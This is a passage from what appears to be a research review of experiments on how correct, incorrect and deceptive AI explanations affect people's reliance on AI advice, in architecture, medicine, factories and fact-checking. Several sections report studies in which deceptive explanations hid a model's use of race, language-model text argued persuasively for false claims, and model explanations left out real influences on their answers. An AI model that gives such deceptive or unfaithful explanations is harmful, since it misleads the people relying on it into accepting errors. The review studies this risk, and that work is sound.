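An incorrect explanation might still do harm once the AI is gone, if people learn the wrong lesson from it. Spitzer and colleagues tested this by having all participants classify buildings alone, six before the main task and another six after it. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions from 0 to 5, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two people. The table gives the results as percentages, with the first column calculated from the published gains.

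| Support in the main task | Alone, before | Alone, after | Gain | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.6% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct reason | 58.8% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect reason | 52.1% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that incorrect reasons impaired people's ability to do the task alone. After the main task, people who had seen incorrect reasons scored 9.2 points lower than those who had seen correct ones (about 0.39 standard deviations), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of the difference was also there from the start. The group that would get correct reasons was 6.7 points ahead on the first test, and it then improved by only 2.5 points more than the other group.

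People shown incorrect reasons scored 2.1 points lower (about 0.08 standard deviations) than people who saw only the AI's answers. With 40 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 9, so the study doesn't show harm but can't rule out substantial harm.

Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy when the AI's support ended, which was slightly larger after incorrect reasons than after correct ones. But this drop partly reflects how much the AI had been helping, because people who lose an infallible adviser will do worse even if they have forgotten nothing. Relative to the group without AI, the extra drop was nearly the same after incorrect reasons (13.1 points) as after answers alone (12.9 points).

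The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect reasons scored 7.8 points lower (about 0.49 standard deviations) than people who had seen only the answers, a difference that was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046). The differences from the group with correct reasons (0.37 standard deviations) and the group without AI (0.16) were not significant. Participants did not describe the styles at the beginning, so the groups may already have differed in how well they could do this, as they did on the first classification test.

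People may have learned to recognise the styles from the 12 correct labels but picked up false ideas from the text about what defines them. These false ideas might do little harm when people judge six similar pictures, but a lot when they have to explain a decision to a client or judge a building that looks untypical. The whole study took about 15 minutes, so "afterwards" means a few minutes later. It would take a much longer study to find out whether people still hold such ideas after a week, or after months of using the same system.

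### How inaccurate an explanation has to be

Real explanations are often partly right, and comparing only correct and incorrect ones misses this. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness by degrees in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people irregular curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. People could hardly find the right stretch without the heat map because the curves had many other peaks and valleys.

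For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the marking sideways so that it covered only part of the relevant stretch and part of an irrelevant one. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
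|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with a perfect heat map, people's predictions were 14.6 points less accurate at 70% overlap (0.76 standard deviations) and 16.5 points less accurate at 55% (0.87). The result at 85% is inconclusive because its interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues see a threshold below which further errors make no difference. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it had almost no room to fall. An easier task might show a steady decline.

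With a perfect heat map, some participants predicted the AI's decisions very well and others did little better than guessing, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right, so inaccurate heat maps seem to have prevented people from working out the rule. Some participants who predicted well still described the wrong pattern, much as people in the architecture experiment could learn to pick the right style without being able to say what defines it.

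Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing faithfulness, because the heat map misrepresented what had determined the AI's output. The results show that an unfaithful heat map can stop people from learning how an AI works. But participants received no advice and made no decisions of their own, so the results don't show whether this makes people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations that hide a fault

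When a false explanation clashes with the output, people may notice that something is wrong, so someone who wants to deceive them will avoid such a clash. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested deliberately deceptive explanations of a conventional model in a criminal-justice setting. The model used features it was not supposed to use, such as race, and explanations that hid this raised people's trust in it.

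In this case a true explanation would have been concerning, because it would have given a lawyer grounds to object to the whole model, including the outputs that happened to be correct. The deceptive explanation removed those grounds, and nothing on the screen contradicted it, so even a careful reader with legal knowledge could not have found the fault without testing the model. An expert birder who is shown three photographs of the wrong species is much better able to notice the error.

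False explanations don't always raise trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to judge whether tweets were offensive and found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. People can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so their trust probably depends more on whether it looks sensible. Consistent with this, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive text from a language model can be more persuasive than honest text.

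Asking users what they think of an explanation is a poor way to find false ones. In the architecture experiment, average trust was 48.8% of the maximum with correct reasons, 47.1% with incorrect reasons and 44.7% without any. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of the explanations matched how well the participants predicted the AI only when the heat maps were fully correct, so users could be satisfied with an inaccurate heat map even if they had learned nothing from it.

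### Errors that researchers make and errors that real methods make

"Incorrect" meant something different in each of these experiments.

| Experiment | Where the errors came from | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | The researchers picked them from a model's real output | The text misdescribed the species the AI had named, or the photographs showed other species |
| Cabitza and colleagues | The researchers prepared them | The reason supported the right answer but was irrelevant to the puzzle |
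| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4o wrote them on request | The reason described another architectural style |
| Baer and colleagues | A program shifted a heat map | The marking partly missed what had determined the output |

The effect of a wrong explanation probably depends heavily on how easy the error is to notice, which researchers control when they choose the errors. Spitzer and colleagues removed mistakes that participants could have spotted by looking at the picture, which are the easiest to find. In ordinary use, a language model explaining a building will sometimes mention a column that isn't there, and people may then reject its answer or learn to ignore its reasons. The experiment gives little evidence of how often either would happen.

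The proportion of incorrect reasons matters too. In the architecture experiment, the people given incorrect reasons saw 12 in a row. Some may have realized the reasons were useless and relied on the AI's answers alone, which would make the harm look smaller than it is when errors are occasional. Others may have learned a false rule more thoroughly because every reason repeated the same kind of mistake. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that an AI in real use would give a mixture of correct and incorrect reasons, and suggest testing different proportions.

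Morrison and colleagues used real output, so the errors were ones a model actually makes, but the researchers still decided how often each kind appeared. Their model was right about 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs they selected from (86%), but only half of the birds that participants saw. Experts beat that 50%, reaching 57% with text explanations and 55% with photographic ones, but they would have found it much harder to beat the model at its normal accuracy.

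These experiments leave out some common faults of real explanation methods. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) mentions, for example, explanations that cite every available feature although most had no influence on the decision. Such an explanation may contain no false statement about a bird or a building, so users have nothing to check it against.

Experiments with invented errors can still show that the content of an explanation changes decisions. Correct advice with a wrong explanation is also a realistic combination, and it has caused errors in a clinical experiment as well. But several of the results come from overlapping teams. Spitzer worked on both the bird and the architecture experiments, and *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, again reports that imperfect explanations affected reliance among 136 people. The matching number suggests that these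 are the same participants, so the paper is probably not an independent replication.

A better test would start with a random sample of explanations from a system that people actually use. Specialists would mark the errors and write a corrected version of each explanation. All participants would get the same advice about the same cases, but one group would also see the original explanations, a second would see the corrected versions, and a third would see no explanation. The difference between the first two groups would show how much harm the method's real errors do at the rate they occur in use. This would work for factual errors about birds, buildings or lungs. But nobody can correct an error about what the model computed without knowing what it actually computed, so for those errors researchers would still need simulated models like the one Baer and colleagues used.

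## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

A doctor knows where pneumonia appears on a chest X-ray, so a heat map that highlights the patient's collarbone should look wrong at once. Chen, Feng and colleagues theorize that people need this kind of knowledge to catch an AI's error from its explanation. Most participants in the experiments so far had little of it. Professionals making decisions in their own field have more, so they should be much harder to mislead.

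*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of AI advice for clinicians, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in 5, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones and doesn't separate correct advice from wrong advice, so it can't show why the results differ.

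### A heat map that should have warned clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Each clinician reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the clinicians assessed two patients without AI advice, six with an AI model's predictions and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

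According to McKnight's Senior Living, three of the six sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. With the biased models, the heat maps highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

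Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how far the advice moved them from that baseline.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, which was not a statistically significant difference. Each group made about 2,000 assessments with biased advice, which gives a margin of error of at least 3 points either way. The heat maps may have recovered nothing, or perhaps 5 points, but almost certainly not most of the loss.

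Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Heat maps did little to stop clinicians from accepting diagnoses of illnesses that patients did not have.

### Why the heat map did not debunk the prediction

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlighted areas were meant to be obviously irrelevant. Her team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was malfunctioning and stop relying on it. In the terms of the mushroom experiments, these explanations were concerning, but clinicians did not treat them that way.

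One possible reason is that they misread the heat map. Jabbour's own account, in Malcom and Smith, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. A clinician who thinks a coloured patch on a bone shows where the AI found the disease may conclude only that the software is bad at locating disease. To recognise the bias, the clinician would have to work out that bone density reveals age and that the model was using age as a shortcut.

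Clinicians who did understand the heat map still couldn't rule out pneumonia on that basis, because a model can reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason. An 80-year-old who can't breathe may well have pneumonia. The sensible response is to ignore the prediction, which would have returned these clinicians to a diagnostic accuracy of about 73%, but that is difficult for anyone who has already read the case with "pneumonia" in mind.

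The rest of the case may also have made the prediction look reasonable. The heat map covered only the X-ray, while the clinicians also had symptoms, an examination and laboratory results. Pneumonia and heart failure share many symptoms, so a clinician looking for support for the wrong diagnosis could probably find some. The heat map would then have discredited the basis for the model's prediction without weakening the clinician's own reasons for accepting it.

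These possibilities call for different remedies, and a small change to the experiment could distinguish them. After each case, the researchers could ask clinicians what the model had relied on. If they can't say, they need training or a clearer display. If they answer "the patient's age" and still accept the diagnosis, a clearer heat map won't help much.

The participants were also not radiologists. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better, and that a web survey differs from work on a ward.

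### Choosing an antidepressant

Psychiatrists were no better protected in an earlier experiment on prescribing. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, of whom 195 worked in psychiatry. Half of the participants had prescribed antidepressants for at least 10 years. Each chose a drug in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no advice, and the other 12 each included a recommendation that the researchers had written to look like a model's output. A third of the recommendations were wrong.

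Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation.

Jacobs and colleagues showed the recommendations in four ways. The first had no explanation. The second had a placebo, a sentence stating that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. The third listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The fourth gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

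| Explanation | Score with a good recommendation | Score with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was bad, clinicians scored significantly lower than the 0.357 they achieved alone only if the explanation gave facts about the patient. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. But the baseline had no AI advice, so the drop reflects both the bad recommendation and the explanation. The fairer comparison is with the same bad recommendation and no explanation, where clinicians scored 0.298. The 95% interval for that score (0.250 to 0.345) overlaps heavily with the interval for facts about the patient (0.214 to 0.310). The experiment provides good evidence that these explanations didn't offset the harm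 from bad advice, but only weak evidence that they increased it.

When the recommendation was bad, explanations that gave prescribing rules had the best score. This makes sense, because a psychiatrist can check a rule against the patient's other illnesses, whereas four correct facts about the patient give no reason to doubt the drug. But the difference between the two kinds of explanation is suggestive at most. A bad recommendation was also easy to recover from in this experiment, because the list beneath it still contained four reasonable drugs.

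Many of these clinicians ignored the advice. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with it were also more confident and scored slightly lower. Ignoring all advice protects professionals from bad advice, but in this experiment it also lowered their scores. The scores may exaggerate the harm, because they measure agreement with five specialists from one part of the United States, and other competent prescribers might disagree with them.

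### Boxes, typical cases and sentences beside chest X-rays

In 2022 in the United States, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two. Some saw a box drawn around the suspicious area, a local explanation because it concerns one image. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, intended as a global explanation of how the AI decides in general. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to look like the output of a good system.

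When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes were right 92.8% of the time and those shown typical X-rays 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with boxes, because three quarters of the advice was correct. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

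One X-ray showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 physicians who received this diagnosis with a box got it right. Of the 23 who received a wrong diagnosis with a box, only 3 got it right. Some would probably have missed such an unusual injury without AI, so the wrong advice may not have caused all 20 errors. But the box didn't prompt many of them to look elsewhere.

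Radiologists rated wrong advice as much less useful than correct advice, and the difference was smaller among physicians from other specialties. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the box or the typical X-ray helped them tell correct advice from wrong.

*Fool Me Once?* tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but did not specialize in it. Each assessed 80 images. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was wrong 30% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. A neural network trained on radiology reports wrote the reasons, which described evidence such as the location and size of a shadow.

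Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7, which let the researchers compare more and less correct explanations accompanying both correct and wrong suggestions. Participants only had to say whether the finding was present, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion was automatically right. This made debunking easier than it would be in an ordinary diagnosis.

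Averaged over all images, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Separating the images by correctness revealed several effects that had cancelled out:

- **Wrong suggestions.** Accuracy with written reasons was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together.
- **Wrong suggestions with relatively correct written reasons.** Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.
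- **Correct suggestions with relatively incorrect explanations.** Here written reasons did best, 6.6 points ahead of heat maps and 5.7 ahead of both together.

Written reasons apparently made people more willing to agree with the AI, regardless of their content. That helped when a correct suggestion came with a bad reason and hurt when a wrong suggestion came with a good one. People responded more to the content of heat maps. When only the map or only the suggestion was correct, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation.

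The combination of heat map and sentence worked best when its correctness did match. The paper gives the gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another, both statistically significant. Perhaps people used the heat map to check the sentence, for example by looking for the described shadow in the highlighted area.

This experiment is some of the best direct evidence that explanations can have strong opposite effects that cancel out in an average. But the researchers made many comparisons, and several of the differences were only just statistically significant. They also chose 80 of 160 annotated images to include all levels of correctness, so the results show how people react to each combination, not how often each would occur in a hospital.

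Participants generally ranked the AI with written reasons first and the one with heat maps last, even though the written reasons misled them more. They also believed that the heat-map AI was 17% less accurate, but every version used the same classifier with the same error rate. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors would therefore probably pick the AI with written reasons.

Longer written explanations may work differently. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received unedited advice from GPT-4, including its errors and fabrications. One group got a single diagnosis with a brief reason or none, another got five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third got step-by-step reasoning. The third group was the most accurate. This may be because step-by-step reasoning gives radiologists more claims to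 check against the scan, but it could also have helped mainly by making correct advice more persuasive. The first group also doesn't show how radiologists perform without explanations, because some of its advice came with a reason. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other experiments here used image classifiers or advice prepared by researchers, so none gives direct evidence about newer general-purpose models.

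### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The largest gain from explanations occurred at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers there to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heat map marking where the AI had detected possible defects.

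Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which contained at least one. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the X-rays with lesions that the radiologists caught, and the X-rays without lesions that they correctly cleared.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
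|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps significantly raised balanced accuracy in both experiments, and neither group took longer to decide. Senoner and colleagues suggest that experts with heat maps followed correct predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often, but this fits only the factory workers. Radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the AI's errors, although the paper reports no significance test for this difference.

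The radiologists' gain came from raising fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that they reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays without heat maps and 23% with them. Avoiding false alarms is useful because each one may lead to a CT scan, but it is different from catching the AI's mistakes. Even with heat maps, the radiologists judged roughly 40 of the 50 images correctly, compared with 45 for the AI alone. However, they found more lesions than the AI, which missed 2 of the 7.

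The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. The workers' improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% is therefore about half a board per person. The improvement was statistically significant for these five boards, but five others with errors that were harder to see might have given a different result.

The heat map for a circuit board is unusually easy to check. A worker can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see in about five seconds whether a component is missing. If the AI has reacted to dust, the worker can see that too. A marked spot on a lung is harder to judge because the radiologist has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion or the place where two blood vessels cross. And when the AI has missed a lesion, a heat map that explains its output may not point to it.

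When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no experience of the factory, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the Siemens workers. Users may need little expertise when an explanation gives them an easy way to check the AI's advice.

### More confident dermatologists and more accurate ones

Studies with dermatologists show why researchers should measure confidence and accuracy separately. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested an AI that explains its diagnoses much as a dermatologist would. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* summarises that study's outcome as greater trust and confidence among the 116 participating clinicians.

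If clinicians' confidence rises on average, they could be surer of correct diagnoses, which may save a patient from having a harmless mole removed, or surer of wrong ones, which is false reassurance.

A later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles while equipment tracked their eye movements. Detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of advice without explanations. If there were equal numbers of melanomas and moles, this is slightly less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The eye movements suggested that people worked harder when they disagreed with the AI, so the explanations did not simply make them stop paying attention.

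*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and an attribution map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, but a gain that small, about a fifth of a scan per surgeon, is easy to miss. The review rated only 8 of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

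*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a similarly limited effect on diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Participants first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's predictions either with or without heat maps and a score for each region of the face. They found the support most useful when it matched their own reasoning, which is also when people are least likely to notice a mistake they share with the AI.

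### What separates the gains from the failures

The main experiments differ in how easily professionals could check the explanation and how often the advice was wrong. The last two columns compare AI advice that came with an explanation to AI advice alone.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | What people could check | Effect with correct advice | Effect with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 2.5% | A marked spot against a faultless board | Followed more often | Overruled more often |
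| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 10% | A marked spot on an X-ray | Followed more often | Overruled less often, but not tested |
| *Fool Me Once?* | 30% | A marked area, a described finding or both | Depended on how correct the explanation was | More errors with text than with heat maps |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 33% | Facts about the patient or prescribing rules | No clear change | No clear change |
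| Jabbour and colleagues | Half from biased models | Whether the marked area was relevant | Slightly more accurate | No clear change |

Being able to check the explanation against the case seems to matter most. The factory workers could decide a case by looking at one spot. Jabbour's clinicians could at best discover that the model's reasoning was bad, and then had to make the diagnosis themselves. Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability predicts this difference. What a person can check also depends on their professional knowledge. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how radiologists judge the spread of a cancer, one type of explanation let them find errors in the AI's readings of individual lesions but not in how it had combined these into a stage.

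**How often the AI is wrong** affects the size of the gain, as it would have in the tutoring experiment. In the lung experiment, heat maps made radiologists 9.7 percentage points more likely to follow a correct prediction and 6.9 points less likely to overrule a wrong one. If 10% of predictions are wrong, the heat maps add about 8 points to accuracy when all errors count equally. If 30% were wrong, as in *Fool Me Once?*, they would add less than 5. If the AI's errors were mostly missed lesions, the heat maps could also start to do more harm than good at a much lower error rate than these figures suggest, because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

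Some studies use only correct advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that visual explanations improved diagnosis by physicians who were not radiologists. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, every case had a correct suggestion, and the researchers warn that wrong advice could have different effects. These gains show that explanations can help people accept good advice, which matters for clinicians who would otherwise reject it. But the studies can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because an explanation that made everyone agree with all advice would have worked just as well.

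**The comparison condition** can make an explanation look much better or worse than it is. As in Haag's pooled results, most of the gain over working alone came from the prediction. The map contributed less than 1 point of the neurosurgeons' 6-point gain, and heat maps contributed 1.5 of the 4.4 points that Jabbour's clinicians gained with the standard model. In the antidepressant study, the explanations looked more harmful than they were, because the harm came mostly from the bad recommendation.

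Expertise might still protect people in ways these experiments were too small to detect, because most of them included only a handful of wrong outputs. The factory and lung experiments would each have needed about 40 wrong outputs to measure reasonably well how people handle the AI's errors. At the error rates Senoner and colleagues used, that means 1,600 circuit boards or 400 X-rays. At their participants' speed, a factory worker could inspect the boards in a little over two hours, and a radiologist could read the X-rays in about 70 minutes.

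## Experiments with explanations written by language models

In the chest X-ray experiment *Fool Me Once?*, written explanations made doctors more willing to agree with the AI, apparently regardless of their content. The network that wrote them could only describe X-rays, but a general language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer to almost any question. Several research groups have tested how such text affects people without special knowledge of the subject.

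### A reason for any answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why a wrong answer was. For example, GPT-4o wrote a fluent paragraph supporting the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, although the true share is about half. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an older model, complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for the same news headlines.

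Similar pictures are harder to produce on demand than written arguments, and in the mushroom game, seeing an odd mixture of species among them helped people reject wrong predictions. When a language model can write a good argument for either answer, its explanations lack this warning sign. In the signal model, this lowers d (the share of wrong outputs whose explanations look suspect), so users have fewer warnings to react to.

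An explanation also need not describe how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, without assuming that these describe why the model gave it. For example, the paragraph on Brazil in their study discussed population figures but did not mention that the model argued for "more than two thirds" because the researchers had told it to.

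A gap between a model's explanation and the actual basis for its answer is harder to see when the model combines several kinds of data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier work reporting that models that process both pictures and text often largely disregard the picture and answer from patterns in language. Such a model could still mention a scratched bumper when explaining its valuation of a car, even if the photo had little effect on the valuation.

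Researchers can measure how often a model's explanations leave out a real influence by planting one. Suppose they add a hint to 100 questions, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and the model switches to the hinted answer 40 times. If its explanations mention the hint in only 10 of those 40 cases, they omit a decisive influence in 75% of them. The experiments below did not include such a test, so they show how people react to explanations but not whether the explanations reflect what influenced the model's answer.

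### What an explanation adds to a bare answer

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people in the United States eight difficult questions each, all with two possible answers. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers appeared alone, and others with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

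| What came with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare correct ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Theta's wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed anyway. The high figures in the last column are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept errors in general, and the differences between rows are more useful.

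Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. Taken alone, that rise could be due to chance, but acceptance of wrong answers also rose from 68.2% to 76.9% when sources were present.

People could tell little from an explanation about whether the answer was correct. On a seven-point scale, they rated the quality of the justification 5.52 on average for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with an explanation. In ordinary use, a follow-up question might expose the error, so this kind of reassurance could do more harm there than in the experiment, where nobody received a reply.

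*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.1, which judged from photographs and technical data whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars but were not dealers. Each person saw 16 listings with advice that was right about 75% of the time, and half the participants also saw written explanations.

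| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the rise in the first row was statistically significant, and the researchers warn against reading it as a sign of better judgement.

The same experiment tested another reassuring display. Some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, as well as the overall verdict. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and both changes were significant. The display affected people only when the two separate verdicts agreed.

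In this experiment, agreement between the separate verdicts was no evidence that the overall advice was right, because the researchers had chosen listings for which the advice was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants had no way of knowing this, and trusting two sources that agree is often sensible. But a designer who plans to display separate verdicts should first check whether the system is more accurate when they agree. If it isn't, the display will make wrong advice more persuasive.

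### Convincing reasons for false claims

The questions used by Kim and colleagues had short factual answers, and most participants had no other information to rely on. Fact-checking is a harder test of written explanations, because people can compare an explanation with evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people online to judge 20 claims each. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claims had been written to fool readers, and half of them were true.

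For each claim, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, read ten passages from Wikipedia and wrote a verdict with a short reason. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the passages. The researchers assigned 16 people to each of five conditions. The table shows how often people in each condition judged claims correctly, with separate figures for claims GPT-3.5 got right and claims it got wrong. The claims are separated this way even for groups that never saw the verdict.

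| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and reason | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and reason | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people who saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation were right about as often as people who saw the passages (74% and 73%), and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When GPT-3.5 was wrong (last column), people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, worse than chance. They often wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and had trusted it.

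Si and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without a reason, so their experiment can't show whether the verdict or the reason misled people. The results for answers without explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggest that a verdict alone can cause much of the harm.

Danry and colleagues compared labels with and without reasons in an online experiment with 589 people. Participants rated how true each statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from GPT-3, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. A wrong label alone increased belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and reduced belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason for the wrong label had a smaller but clear further effect, increasing belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and reducing belief in true ones by another 0.72.

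These explanations were selected for quality. GPT-3 wrote several for each headline, and the researchers ranked them automatically and removed unsuitable ones. Someone planning a misinformation campaign might do the same, but an ordinary chatbot would also show people its weaker explanations.

The finding that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones may partly reflect how the researchers measured persuasion. They compared the size of the change in people's ratings, a comparison they had not planned in advance. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 out of 5. An honest explanation can raise the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3. If people's first ratings tended to be right, deceptive explanations had more room to change them and would appear more persuasive even if the arguments were equally good. The comparison between deceptive explanations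 and bare labels is better evidence, because the labels were wrong in both groups.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed a false headline slightly more than others did after reading a deceptive explanation of it. The researchers didn't test what people actually knew, so this may reflect overconfidence more than knowledge. Participants' scores on a short test of careful thinking made no detectable difference.

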